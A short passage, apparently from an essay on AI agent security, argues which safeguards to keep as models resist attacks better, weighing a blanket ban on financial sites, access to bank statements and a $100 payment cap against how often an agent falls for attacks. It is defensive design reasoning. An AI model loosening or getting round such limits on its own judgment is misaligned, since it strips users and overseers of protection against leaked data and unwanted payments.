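As models become harder to trick, developers should keep the limits that rarely get in users' way and loosen the ones that often do. A ban on every financial site was hard to justify even in 2025, because it also blocks harmless research. Whether to let an agent read a bank statement is a closer decision, and it should depend heavily on how reliable the model is, because a spending cap can't limit the harm from a leaked statement. A $100 payment limit is worth keeping whether the agent falls for one attack in nine or one in a thousand,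 because it doesn't stop a user from paying an $84 electricity bill.
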